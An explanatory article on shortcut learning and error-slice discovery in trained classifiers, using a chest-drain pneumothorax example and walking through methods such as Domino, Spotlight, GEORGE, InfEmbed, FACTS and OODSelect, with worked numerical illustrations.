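# Finding unknown shortcuts and failure groups in trained models

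## Shortcuts, slices and what it takes to find one

A machine learning model learns whatever patterns help it reproduce the labels in its training examples, and some of those patterns have nothing to do with the task. An image classifier can recognise horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and it will keep scoring well as long as the horse pictures carry the tag. Researchers call the tag a *spurious feature* because it predicts the label in the data but has no meaningful connection to the task. A spurious feature is a *shortcut* if a trained model relies on it, meaning that changing the feature while holding the rest of the input fixed changes the model's output.

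Other terms describe where a model fails. A *slice* is a group of examples that share a property a person can name, such as photographs taken at night. An *error slice* is a slice on which the model does clearly worse than on the rest of the data. Shortcuts cause error slices, and *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) lists two other common causes: examples of a kind that is rare in the training data, and examples of a kind that is often mislabeled. A model can also do worse on a slice because the signs it has to detect are faint. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a hip-fracture detector that caught 98% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones.

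### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a hospital collects 1,000 chest X-rays to train a model to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air and is easy to see on an X-ray.

| | Drain visible | No drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No collapsed lung | 20 | 780 | 800 |
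| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Suppose the model uses only the drain, labeling an X-ray "collapsed" whenever it detects one. It classifies 160 + 780 = 940 X-rays correctly, an accuracy of 94%, but misses all 40 patients who have a collapsed lung and no drain. Nobody has treated those patients yet, so they are the ones whose doctors would have learned something from a correct diagnosis.

A real model behaved in much the same way. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a radiologist review the mistakes of a classifier for ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest films. Many of the collapsed lungs that the classifier had missed showed no drain. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set and found that 80% had a drain. The team scored the classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing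 and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. An AUC of 0.77 is well above guessing, so the real model had learned something about lungs too and was less crude than the invented one.

### Why ordinary testing misses it

Developers normally test a model on data they held back from training. If they split the data at random, drains are about as common among the collapsed lungs in the test set as in the training set, and the drain rule scores about 94% again. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that validation and test data often carry the same spurious correlation as the training data, so accuracy stays high through model selection and evaluation. It drops when somebody uses the model where the correlation is different.

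In an emergency department where 200 of 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung and nobody has a drain yet, the invented model would answer "healthy" every time. It would miss all 200 cases and still be 80% accurate, which might not alarm a person who sees only the average. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports a real example. CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray classifier, did poorly on collapsed lungs without tubes, and the same classifier's results improved notably when the test cases included a larger share of patients with tubes.

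The shortcut would be harder to find if all 200 patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and none of the 800 others did. The drain rule would then score 100%, so the test set would contain no errors and therefore no error slice. A method that starts from a model's errors could not find the shortcut, even though the model relies only on the drain.

### What a discovery has to establish

A model uses a shortcut when a feature predicts the label in the data, the model relies on that feature, and the feature is irrelevant to the task. Each of these three claims requires different evidence.

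Counting X-rays is enough to measure how well a drain predicts a collapsed lung, without running the model. In the invented data, 89% of the X-rays with a drain show a collapsed lung, compared with 5% of those without one.

Showing that a model relies on a feature requires testing the model. The cleanest evidence comes from erasing the drain from an X-ray, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the output changes. Researchers often compare different patients instead. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) found that their classifiers gave higher scores for a collapsed lung when a drain was present. This held in two public datasets, for men and for women, and whether or not the lung had collapsed. The result is strong evidence, but it doesn't quite meet the definition of reliance, because patients with drains may differ from other patients in ways that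 also show on the X-ray. A feature can also predict the label very well without the model using it. Reporting such a feature as a shortcut is a *false alarm*.

Irrelevance is harder to establish, because no amount of data can settle it. The thin line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung on an X-ray predicts the diagnosis, and a good model relies on it. In every count and experiment described so far, the line looks just like the drain. Recognizing the drain as the shortcut requires the medical knowledge that the line is a sign of the condition, while doctors insert the drain to treat a condition they have already found.

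Whether a feature is spurious also depends on what the model is for. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of a classifier that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds using the background. The background is spurious if the task is to identify the bird. But if the task is to sort the birds in the same photographs by habitat, the model should use the background, and the bird's own features are spurious.

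Researchers don't agree on what makes a feature irrelevant, either. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed the machine learning literature and found that very few papers used a causal definition. Most authors objected to a correlation on one of four other grounds: it has no bearing on the task, it fails to generalise to new data, a human would not use it, or it does harm. These grounds can conflict. The drain rule would generalise quite well to a second hospital that treats its patients the same way, and a human reader might also take the drain as a hint. But the rule does serious harm because it misses the people in danger. A discovery tool can point out the drain to a doctor, but the doctor has to decide whether it is a problem.

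### Known and unknown suspects

Somebody who already suspects the drain can check it by labelling which X-rays show one and comparing the model's results with and without it. Most of the work is the labelling, which can be a nuisance because hospitals and dataset builders rarely record such things. CheXpert, another public collection of chest X-rays, has no drain labels. For the experiments in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), the researchers trained a second classifier to spot drains, ran it over the frontal X-rays in the collection and discarded the images on which it was unsure. They then built training data in which 75% of the collapsed-lung cases contained a drain. This is a version of the *planted shortcut*, a common device in which experimenters deliberately put a spurious feature into the training data so that they know the right answer when they test a tool.

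Some suspected failure groups are very easy to check, yet people still skip the check. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five open models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and broke the results down by diagnosis, which the dataset already records. Two of the models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, detected none of 432 collapsed lungs. Their overall accuracy, 53% and 52%, already showed that they did little better than guessing, which gives 50%. Overall accuracy was more misleading for the two better models. MedGemma had the highest, 70% against 62% for Lingshu, but it found only 38% of the collapsed lungs, while Lingshu found 67%. A hospital that wanted to detect collapsed lungs and chose by overall accuracy would have picked the model that missed more of them. Lingshu also came out ahead on a second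 collection after Kale and Bajwa accounted for false positives.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that if the person listing suspected subgroups leaves out an important one, the labelling offers no protection against failures in it. Standard practice in medicine is to split the test data by recorded attributes such as age and sex. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), this misses anything that clinical records omit, including differences in the image signal itself.

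Recorded attributes can also reveal a gap without explaining it. Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray classifiers performed differently on men and women, even when the training data contained equal numbers of each. Olesen and colleagues sorted X-rays into groups that their classifier represented similarly, then looked at what the images in the best- and worst-performing groups had in common, and again found drains. In CheXpert, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women without a collapsed lung had a drain. On a test set built with equal drain rates for the two sexes, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant.

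Earlier work had already pointed to drains as a possible shortcut, but the same study also found one that the researchers had not seen reported before. For atelectasis, a condition in which part of the lung fails to inflate, they noticed heart monitor cables in the images and labelled samples of 100 to check. Among patients without the condition, cables appeared in 95% of the sample from the worst group and 10% of the sample from the best. Among patients with it, the pattern reversed, with 50% in the worst group and 99% in the best. This pattern would be expected if the classifier treated cables as a sign of disease. However, nobody tested this by erasing the cables, so the classifier's reliance on them remains a well-supported guess.

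### What discovery tools receive and return

A *slice discovery method* is an algorithm that does this kind of sorting. Eyuboglu and colleagues give the standard formulation. The method receives a trained model and a set of labelled examples. It returns a number of slicing functions, each of which takes an example with its label and answers 1 (in the group) or 0 (not in the group). A slice S counts as a failure if the model's average score inside it is lower than its average score outside it by more than a margin ε, which the user picks to suit the application:

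E[score | in S] < E[score | not in S] − ε

In the invented data, accuracy is 0% on the slice of 40 untreated patients and 98% outside it, so the gap exceeds any sensible margin. The method succeeds if, for every true error slice, at least one of the returned functions picks out mostly members of that slice. A common way to score this is *precision-at-10*, the share of the ten top-ranked examples in a proposed slice that belong to the true one.

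The search returns a group of X-rays with no description of what they have in common. Someone still has to look at them and notice that the drain is missing, which is why Eyuboglu and colleagues require that a slice be coherent as well as that the model make many errors on it.

An *attribution map* scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to one output, and people usually view it as a heatmap over the image. A *counterfactual* is an input edited as little as possible to change the model's output or one chosen property. Both concern a single image, so a person must look at many of them, or have an algorithm group them, to find a general pattern in the model's behavior.

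Many of these tools compare inputs by their *embeddings*, the lists of numbers by which a network represents them. Training arranges embeddings so that similar inputs lie close together, so a tool can search for regions crowded with errors, which would not work with raw pixels. The embeddings may come from the model under test or from a separate network. One popular choice is CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and texts and places both in one embedding space, so that a photograph of a bird against the sky lies near a phrase describing it. A tool can then compare a group of photographs with a list of phrases and propose a name for what the photographs share. However, embeddings can separate inputs only by what they encode. Training pushes a network to ignore variation that is irrelevant to its task, so a group of failures that differs from the rest only in that variation may be hard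 to find in the network's own embeddings.

### High averages in current models

The strongest models of late 2026 have close to perfect averages on easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 of them on 544 prompts that most people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, explains that a stricter score counts a family as solved only if the model solves all four variants across repeated attempts. On that score, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

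These figures do not estimate how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one of five slightly older models had already answered wrongly. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, while prompts with images make up 58% of the exam. The team searched for known kinds of failure, starting with widely shared social media posts in which people had caught models making elementary mistakes.

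## Grouping a model's errors in embedding space

A model's mistakes are the most direct evidence of where it fails, but reading through them from the worst down rarely reveals a pattern. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) tried this with a model that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative, ranking the reviews by *loss*, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the label in the dataset. The reviews with the highest loss were almost all mislabelled. One reviewer called a CD a waste of money and complained that one star was too many, but had given it at least four. The model had correctly classified the review as negative, and the loss was high because the label was wrong.

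Slice discovery methods look instead for mistakes that lie close together in an embedding. Most of them follow the same steps:

1. Run the trained model on labelled examples that it did not see in training, and record the embedding, output and loss of each.
2. Group the examples so that each group holds similar inputs and some groups hold mostly errors.
3. Rank the groups by how badly the model does on them.
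4. Show a person a few typical examples from the worst groups, so that the person can work out what they share.

The examples must be new to the model. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) explains that a large network fits its training data almost perfectly, so the few errors left there reveal little about how it will handle other inputs. Like the previous section's definition, the paper requires the model to do worse on a slice by more than a margin ε, but it compares the average loss in the slice with the average over all the data. That condition can be checked with a few lines of code. Coherence is harder to check because it has no agreed formula, and the methods differ mainly in what they use as a substitute.

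### Clusters within a class

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, gave an argument for why this kind of search should work. The last layer of a classifier computes its answer only from the embedding. If films of collapsed lungs with and without a drain had the same distribution of embeddings, the model would do equally well on both. So if it does worse on the films without a drain, their embeddings must lie at least partly apart from the others, and a larger gap in accuracy means a larger separation. These films may not form a tidy cluster, but they can't be completely mixed in with the others.

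The GEORGE method takes one class at a time. It compresses the model's embeddings to a few dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together, and then clusters them. Standard clustering algorithms often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and the small clusters are often the rare subclasses on which the model fails. GEORGE therefore uses the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, to choose the number of clusters. It then splits the data more finely to find small clusters that the first pass missed, and discards the splits that look spurious.

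Sohoni and colleagues wanted the clusters mostly so they could train a second model to do well on its worst cluster. That doesn't require anyone to describe what a cluster contains, but explaining the model's errors does. When d'Eon and colleagues ran GEORGE on a classifier that predicts perceived gender from photographs of faces, the images in each of the worst clusters had the same label but little else in common.Iamges with bad camera angles, bad lighting and covered faces were grouped together.

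### Regions of high loss

Spotlight, the method that d'Eon and colleagues proposed, doesn't divide up the whole dataset. It searches for one region of the embedding space where the loss is high. The region has a centre μ and a precision τ, which sets how narrow it is, and each example with embedding xᵢ gets a weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge. The algorithm adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss while keeping the sum of the weights at or above S. Without this constraint, the best region would shrink to the single example with the highest loss. The search starts with a region covering the whole dataset and gradually narrows it. To find another region, the algorithm reduces each example's loss in proportion to the weight it just received, then runs again.

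The team set S to 2% of the data for images and 5% for other inputs. Smaller regions were too selective to show a pattern, and the largest included too much. On the face classifier, successive spotlights highlighted faces in profile, young children, faces in shadow, Black faces in poor light and Asian faces, although the algorithm had no labels for age, race or pose. On the Amazon reviews, reading the examples wasn't enough, so the researchers counted which words were unusually common in each region. The first region consisted of reviews in Spanish, which the model, trained only on English, repeatedly classified as negative.

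Spotlight can also group examples from different classes, which GEORGE cannot. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it found groups such as tools and dogs, where the model recognised the general category but confused the specific classes. d'Eon and colleagues also reported less clear results on a question-answering dataset and on chest X-rays.

### Domino's mixture model

A search by loss alone cannot distinguish false positives from false negatives, since both have a high loss. The two errors usually have different causes. In the hypothetical hospital in the previous section, the model misses sick patients without a drain and classifies healthy patients with a drain as sick. A region that mixed these errors would hide the drain's role in both.

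One obvious remedy is to add the loss to the embedding as an extra coordinate and cluster as usual. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often failed, probably because the other dimensions drowned out the one that mattered. Domino uses a *mixture model* instead, a statistical description of data as a blend of several overlapping groups. Each slice j has four ingredients:

- a probability that a random example belongs to it;
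- a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of embeddings, with its own centre and its own spread along each dimension;
- a distribution over the true labels;
- a distribution over the model's predictions.

For example i, write zᵢ for the embedding, yᵢ for the true label and ŷᵢ for the model's prediction. The algorithm looks for the ingredients that maximise the log-likelihood:

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(slice j) · P(zᵢ | slice j) · P(yᵢ | slice j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | slice j)^γ

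Multiplying the last three probabilities assumes that the embedding, label and prediction are independent of one another within a slice. They are not independent across the whole dataset, because a decent model's predictions follow the labels. Suppose a slice consists of equal numbers of missed cases and false alarms. Half its labels are "collapsed" and half its predictions are "collapsed", so the formula gives each film a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼ for its label and prediction together. If the misses and the false alarms each have their own slice, that probability rises to 1. The independence assumption therefore favours slices with a single type of error.

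Expectation-maximisation fits the model by alternating between estimating which slice each example belongs to and updating the parameters of every slice. When Eyuboglu and colleagues started from ordinary clusters of embeddings, the resulting slices mixed right and wrong answers. So they start instead with slices that each come almost entirely from one cell of the confusion matrix, the table that counts examples by true label and prediction.

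The likelihood can be as high for a tidy cluster of correct answers as for one of errors, so Domino fits 25 slices and keeps those with the largest gap between predictions and labels. The gap is the sum of the absolute differences over the classes. If 80% of the patients in a slice have a collapsed lung and the model reports one in 10%, the gap is 0.7 for "collapsed" plus 0.7 for "healthy", or 1.4 out of a possible 2. A slice split evenly between misses and false alarms would score 0 even though every answer in it is wrong, so the ranking depends on the earlier steps to separate the error types.

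Domino takes its embeddings from CLIP or a similar model, which also lets it propose a phrase for each slice. The classifier's own embeddings generally worked less well, but the difference was much smaller for slices caused by a shortcut, since a model that relies on drains has to represent them somewhere. For these slices, listing the cells of the confusion matrix sometimes did better than the mixture model. This could happen in the invented hospital, where the 40 missed patients are exactly the 40 without a drain, so there is nothing left to cluster.

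### What gamma does to four X-rays

The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. In this invented example, all four patients have a collapsed lung and the embedding is a single number.

| X-ray | View | Embedding | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Front | 0 | Collapsed (right) |
| B | Front | 1 | Healthy (wrong) |
| C | Side | 3 | Collapsed (right) |
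| D | Side | 4 | Healthy (wrong) |

Suppose there are two equally likely slices, each with a variance of 1, and every film belongs wholly to one of them. All the films have the same label, so the label contributes nothing, and the constants cancel. The log-likelihood then reduces to minus half the sum of the films' squared distances to their slice centres, plus γ times the sum of the log-probabilities of the predictions.

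Grouping by view puts A with B and C with D. The centres are 0.5 and 3.5, every film is 0.5 from its centre, and the embedding term is −½ × 4 × 0.25 = −0.5. Each slice is half right and half wrong, so every prediction has a probability of ½, and the prediction term is 4 × log ½ = −2.77, multiplied by γ. Grouping by answer puts A with C and B with D. Every film is then 1.5 from its centre, so the embedding term is −4.5, but the predictions within each slice agree, so the prediction term is 0.

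| Grouping | Embedding term | Prediction term | Total, γ = 1 | Total, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By view | −0.5 | −2.77γ | −3.3 | −28.2 |
| By answer | −4.5 | 0 | −4.5 | −4.5 |

The method chooses the split with the higher total. At γ = 1, it groups the films by view, and both slices look coherent, but the model performs equally well on them. At γ = 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used, it groups the films by answer, and one slice consists entirely of errors. The grouping changes from view to answer at a γ of about 1.44.

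The second grouping is useful to a doctor if B and D share a relevant feature, such as a missing drain. If B lacks a drain and D is blurred, the slice is only a list of two unrelated errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower γ when the slices look incoherent and raise it when the model isn't doing badly on them, so users need to look at the results before choosing γ.

### Fewer dimensions, and a warning about error rates

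Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, noticed that few earlier methods clustered in very few dimensions, where clustering is generally easier. Their method, PlaneSpot, takes one class at a time and compresses each of the classifier's embeddings to two numbers, using a tool biologists developed to identify cell types. It then adds a third number, the model's confidence in the correct class, multiplied by a weight the user chooses. A similar extra coordinate failed before Domino, but two other numbers are much less likely than hundreds to outweigh it.

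PlaneSpot fits a Gaussian mixture to the three numbers and chooses the number of clusters with a standard criterion that penalises needless ones. It ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors, which keeps a cluster of just two misclassified films from reaching the top. A cluster of 40 films, all misclassified, scores 1 × 40 = 40, while one of 200 films with 50 errors scores 0.25 × 50 = 12.5.

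Plumb and colleagues also warn that the error rate of a discovered group can be misleading. Suppose a model recognises 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that seeks out errors may return only the other 10%, and a person looking at those would conclude that the model always fails on such pictures. The next step should be to collect photographs of zebras with people without regard to the model's answers, and measure its accuracy on those.

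### Two other definitions of coherence

A model can misclassify two similar-looking X-rays for different reasons. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) therefore call a slice coherent if its errors have the same root cause, and they look for that cause in the training data. An *influence function* estimates how much removing one training example and retraining the model would change the loss on a test example. Repeating this for every training example gives each test example a long profile, and test examples with similar profiles are affected by the same training examples in similar ways. The method, InfEmbed, compresses each profile into a short vector and groups the vectors with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns every point to the nearest of k centres.

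Wang and colleagues work out what this means in the simple case that uses only the model's last layer. Two examples tend to land in the same cluster if the following number is high:

(y − p)·(y′ − p′) × (x·x′)

Here x is an example's embedding, y is its label, with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and p is the model's predicted probabilities. Marked symbols refer to the second example. If the model misses a collapsed lung by giving collapse a 10% probability, y − p is (0.9, −0.9). When the second example is a similar miss, the first factor is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. It is −1.62 for a false alarm of the same size, and 0.09 for a collapse correctly identified with 95% confidence. If the embeddings are similar, so that the second factor is positive, misses group together and stay apart from false alarms. Domino needs the setting γ to separate them, but InfEmbed does so without a setting.

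A user must still choose the number of clusters. In a variant of the method, the user instead sets a minimum size and a maximum accuracy, and the algorithm splits clusters until some qualify or they become too small. Unlike Domino, InfEmbed needs the training data and the model's gradients. Influence estimates can also be unreliable. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) decided against using them for their own method in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, partly because they are fragile in modern deep networks.

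Yu and colleagues measure a group's coherence directly in the embedding. They link each example to its k nearest neighbours and calculate the average number of links each member of a group has to other members. They call this average *manifold compactness*. The variance of the embeddings is a simpler measure, but it can be higher for a narrower group. In a collection of celebrity photographs, it was higher for blond men than for blond people in general. Compactness increased every time the researchers narrowed a group.

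Their algorithm gives each example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢ · lossᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ

where qᵢⱼ is 1 if example j is among the nearest neighbours of example i and 0 otherwise. The weights may add up to no more than a chosen share of the dataset. The first sum rewards high loss and the second rewards compactness, so λ has the job that γ has in Domino. To find another slice, the user removes the first from the data and repeats the search.

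The formula needs only a loss, so it also works for tasks other than classification. Yu and colleagues applied it to a model that locates objects in driving scenes, and the slices for pedestrians and for traffic lights both consisted of pictures taken at night. Among the blond celebrities, the algorithm found a slice of men. The result for chest X-rays is harder to interpret. Among patients with a disease, the sampled films in the slice were all frontal views, and the classifier's accuracy on the slice was 31.5%, compared with 45.5% for all such patients. But the algorithm picked films with a high loss, so the 31.5% is not an estimate for frontal films in general.

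### Asking a person which errors belong together

Even after a person recognises the pattern in a few examples, someone still has to find the rest of the slice. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) start with a mistake by GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, which answered that Montreal is further north than London. Perhaps it associates cold cities with the north. A program could then propose a similar question, such as whether moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris means going north or south (GPT-5 also got this wrong), and ask a person whether the two errors belong together.

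A person first marks a small set of examples as inside or outside the slice. A small classifier learns from these to predict membership using a language model's embeddings. The program then uses a selection rule to pick another example for the person to label, retrains the classifier with the new label, and repeats until the labeling budget runs out. The most effective rules selected the examples on which the classifier was least certain.

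Zhang and colleagues tested this on online comments labelled for toxicity, using embeddings from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. On several slices, the classifier reached competitive accuracy with 2 to 10% of the available membership labels. The 2% figure comes from the "disagree" slice, where 250 of the 12,504 labels gave 85.8% accuracy. That setup needed careful tuning. A simpler classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels when it used the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts an embedding into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

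The saving was largest for slices that could be recognized from a comment's wording. A few hundred labels were enough for comments that mention women or Christians, while classifiers for some slices defined by readers' reactions, such as "sad", barely improved with fewer than 1,000. An accuracy of 85.8% is hard to judge without knowing how common the slice is, since a classifier that always predicts "no" scores 80% on a slice that contains a fifth of the comments. The experiment shows that a person can map a known kind of failure with little effort, but it did not test whether the procedure finds kinds that nobody had thought of, because people had defined all of these slices beforehand.

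### Shortcuts that cause no errors

A more basic limit of methods that start from errors is that they need *counterexamples*, inputs where the cue points to the wrong label. A shortcut causes errors only on these inputs. If the held-out data contain none, as in the invented hospital when drains and collapsed lungs always coincide, there is no high-loss group to find, so a better embedding or another value of γ won't help.

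This can happen even when the correlation is imperfect. Suppose one collapsed lung in 1,000 lacks a drain and the held-out data contain 200 collapsed lungs. The chance that all 200 have a drain is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. Even a few counterexamples may not be enough. With 1,000 films and Spotlight's setting of 2%, the region must contain at least 20 films, so five counterexamples would share it with at least 15 others.

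*FACTS*, by Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to find a shortcut that the model's errors do not reveal. It first retrains the model with heavy weight decay, a penalty on large weights that leaves the model able to learn only a simple rule. This increases the model's reliance on the shortcut if the shortcut is easier to learn than the task, as the paper assumes. *FACTS* tries several penalty strengths and keeps the one for which the probability of the correct label varies most within each class. A large variation suggests that the model is confidently right about images where the shortcut predicts the correct label and confidently wrong about the others.

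The second step fits a mixture model to each class separately, much as Domino does for the whole dataset. It multiplies the probability of an example's CLIP embedding by the probability of the retrained model's raw outputs, raised to a power α that works like γ. The raw outputs contain more information than the predicted label, which may help identify counterexamples that the retrained model still classifies correctly. In one test, most training photographs taken on grass showed birds. The two worst slices FACTS found for the bird class were birds on water (21% accuracy) and birds at sunset (22%), while a slice of birds on grass had 100% accuracy.

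FACTS solves one version of the problem, in which a large network can memorise the few counterexamples in its training data and so make no errors on them. On a training set where 95% of the images with a given background belonged to one class, the ordinary model's accuracy on counterexamples differed from its accuracy on the other images by only 0.001. Retraining with the penalty widened the gap to 0.23, which made the counterexamples visible.

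FACTS needs fewer visible errors than the other methods, but it still needs some examples that break the correlation. Yenamandra and colleagues define their target as the set of these examples, and all their test settings contain some, with correlations between 75% and 98%. In a hospital where drains and collapsed lungs always occur together, the retrained model would rely on the drain even more heavily and would still answer every case correctly.

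Its strength also creates a risk of false alarms, because heavy weight decay might make the retrained model rely on a cue that the original model does not use. A slice from FACTS is good evidence of a correlation in the data, but the developer has to test the original model to establish that it uses that correlation.

### Counterexamples from another source

If the developer's own data contain no counterexamples, another hospital's might. Researchers often test models on such data, and they have usually found that the models that do best on data like their training set also do best elsewhere. Some took this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. Salaudeen and colleagues suspected that the average was hiding them, which can happen as in this invented example of three models:

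| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Second hospital, 700 ordinary films | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Second hospital, 300 counterexamples | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| Second hospital, all 1,000 films | 74% | 76% | 78% |

Model C performs best overall at both hospitals but worst on the counterexamples, as one would expect if part of its advantage comes from using the drain.

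Their method, OODSelect, looks for such a subset without knowing what the cue is. (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning data that differ from the training data in some systematic way.) The researchers train many models on the same data and build a table with a row for each model and a column for each example from the new source, recording which models got which examples right. The algorithm then chooses a fixed number of examples to minimize the correlation between the models' accuracy on the original source and their accuracy on the chosen examples. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the algorithm gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually, with a penalty for departing from the chosen number of examples.

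The effect was large in some datasets and small in others. For models that identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras, the correlation was 0.89 on all the pictures from a new location but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000, about a sixth of them. For chest X-rays, it was 0.86 on all 71,433 images from a new source but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. In a dataset of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the examples.

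A search through that many examples could produce a negative correlation by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the examples with one set of models and measured the correlation on others. The correlation was still negative, though weaker, when the two sets had entirely different architectures. Selecting the examples that most models got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so OODSelect was not just collecting hard or mislabelled cases. Selecting the examples furthest from the training data in CLIP's embedding space didn't work either, which is a reason to be cautious about methods that rely on distance alone.

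It is much less clear what the chosen examples have in common. In the X-ray subset, 68% of patients were in one category of conditions of the lung's lining, compared with 61% overall, and the proportion of films with medical devices also differed. The researchers had AI models describe the subsets of ordinary photographs, but got phrases such as "extreme weather conditions" and judged the approach unreliable. They also show that subsets of different sizes overlap more than they would by chance. The selection is therefore consistent, though a person may not be able to name what the examples share.

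OODSelect also requires training many models, up to 4,200 for a dataset, and its result describes a whole population of models. A developer with one model can measure its accuracy on the published subsets. For vision-language models that had not been trained specifically on these datasets, the correlations on the subsets stayed positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues don't take this as evidence of robustness, because the home data and the subsets may both have been new to those models, or both in their training data.

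The new source also has to contain cases that break the correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues note that an association found throughout the real world will appear in both the training and the test data and look harmless. If the second hospital also takes its X-rays only after inserting the drain, those X-rays contain no counterexamples either.

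## Describing error groups in words

A developer who receives 40 misclassified photographs has to work out what they share before collecting more like them or repairing the model. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of methods for doing this. "Slice-then-tag" methods find the group first and then look for words that fit it. "Tag-then-slice" methods start with words and look for combinations on which the model fails.

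### Finding the group first

Domino uses its CLIP embeddings to name slices as well as to find them. Eyuboglu and colleagues begin with a list of candidate phrases from any suitable source. For each slice, Domino then does the following:

1. It averages the embeddings of the pictures in the slice.
2. It subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class.
3. It takes the dot product of the result with each phrase's embedding (multiplying matching numbers and adding up) and returns the phrase with the highest score.

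In this invented example, a classifier fails on waterbirds photographed in a forest. Each embedding has three numbers, which stand for bird, lake and forest. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, without such clear meanings. A waterbird on a lake has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), and one in a forest has (0.8, 0, 0.6). If nine in ten waterbirds are on a lake, the class average is (0.8, 0.54, 0.06). The slice contains only forest pictures, so subtracting the class average from the slice average gives (0, −0.54, 0.54).

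| Phrase | Embedding | Score without subtraction | Score with subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a bird" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0 |
| "a lake" | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | −0.54 |
| "a forest" | (0, 0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Without the subtraction, Domino would name the slice "a bird", which is true of every picture in the class.

The winning phrase can still describe the slice poorly. If half the pictures in the slice showed a lake, the slice average would be (0.8, 0.3, 0.3) and the difference (0, −0.24, 0.24). "A forest" would win again, with a lower score, although it would fit only half the pictures. In Domino's tests on natural images, the right name or a synonym ranked first for 35% to 41% of the slices, depending on the cause of the errors.

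A group is harder to name when what its members share is a missing object. In the invented hospital, the missed patients are the ones without a drain. The subtraction gives a negative number for drains, so "a chest drain" gets a very low score. Domino could name this group correctly only if the list contained a phrase such as "no chest drain" and the embedding placed that phrase far from "a chest drain".

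Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for a direction instead of a cluster. For each class, they take the CLIP embeddings of held-out pictures and train a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that best separates the model's errors from its correct answers. The direction w at right angles to the boundary runs from errors to successes. They then compare each detailed caption c with a plain reference caption r, such as "a photo of a cat":

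score(c) = w · (c − r) / ‖c − r‖

Subtracting r leaves only what the extra words add, and the caption with the lowest score describes the hardest pictures. For a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, the method described the hard cats as white cats on grass, while brown cats were easy. The boundary's accuracy on new pictures also indicates how consistent the errors are, because no flat boundary will predict randomly scattered errors well.

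Jain and colleagues used CLIP embeddings instead of the classifier's own because a classifier can memorise unusual training examples. If it memorises the few images of old women in its training data, their embeddings may look nothing like those of images of old women it has not seen. The method finds only one direction per class, so it captures only the most prominent failure in each class.

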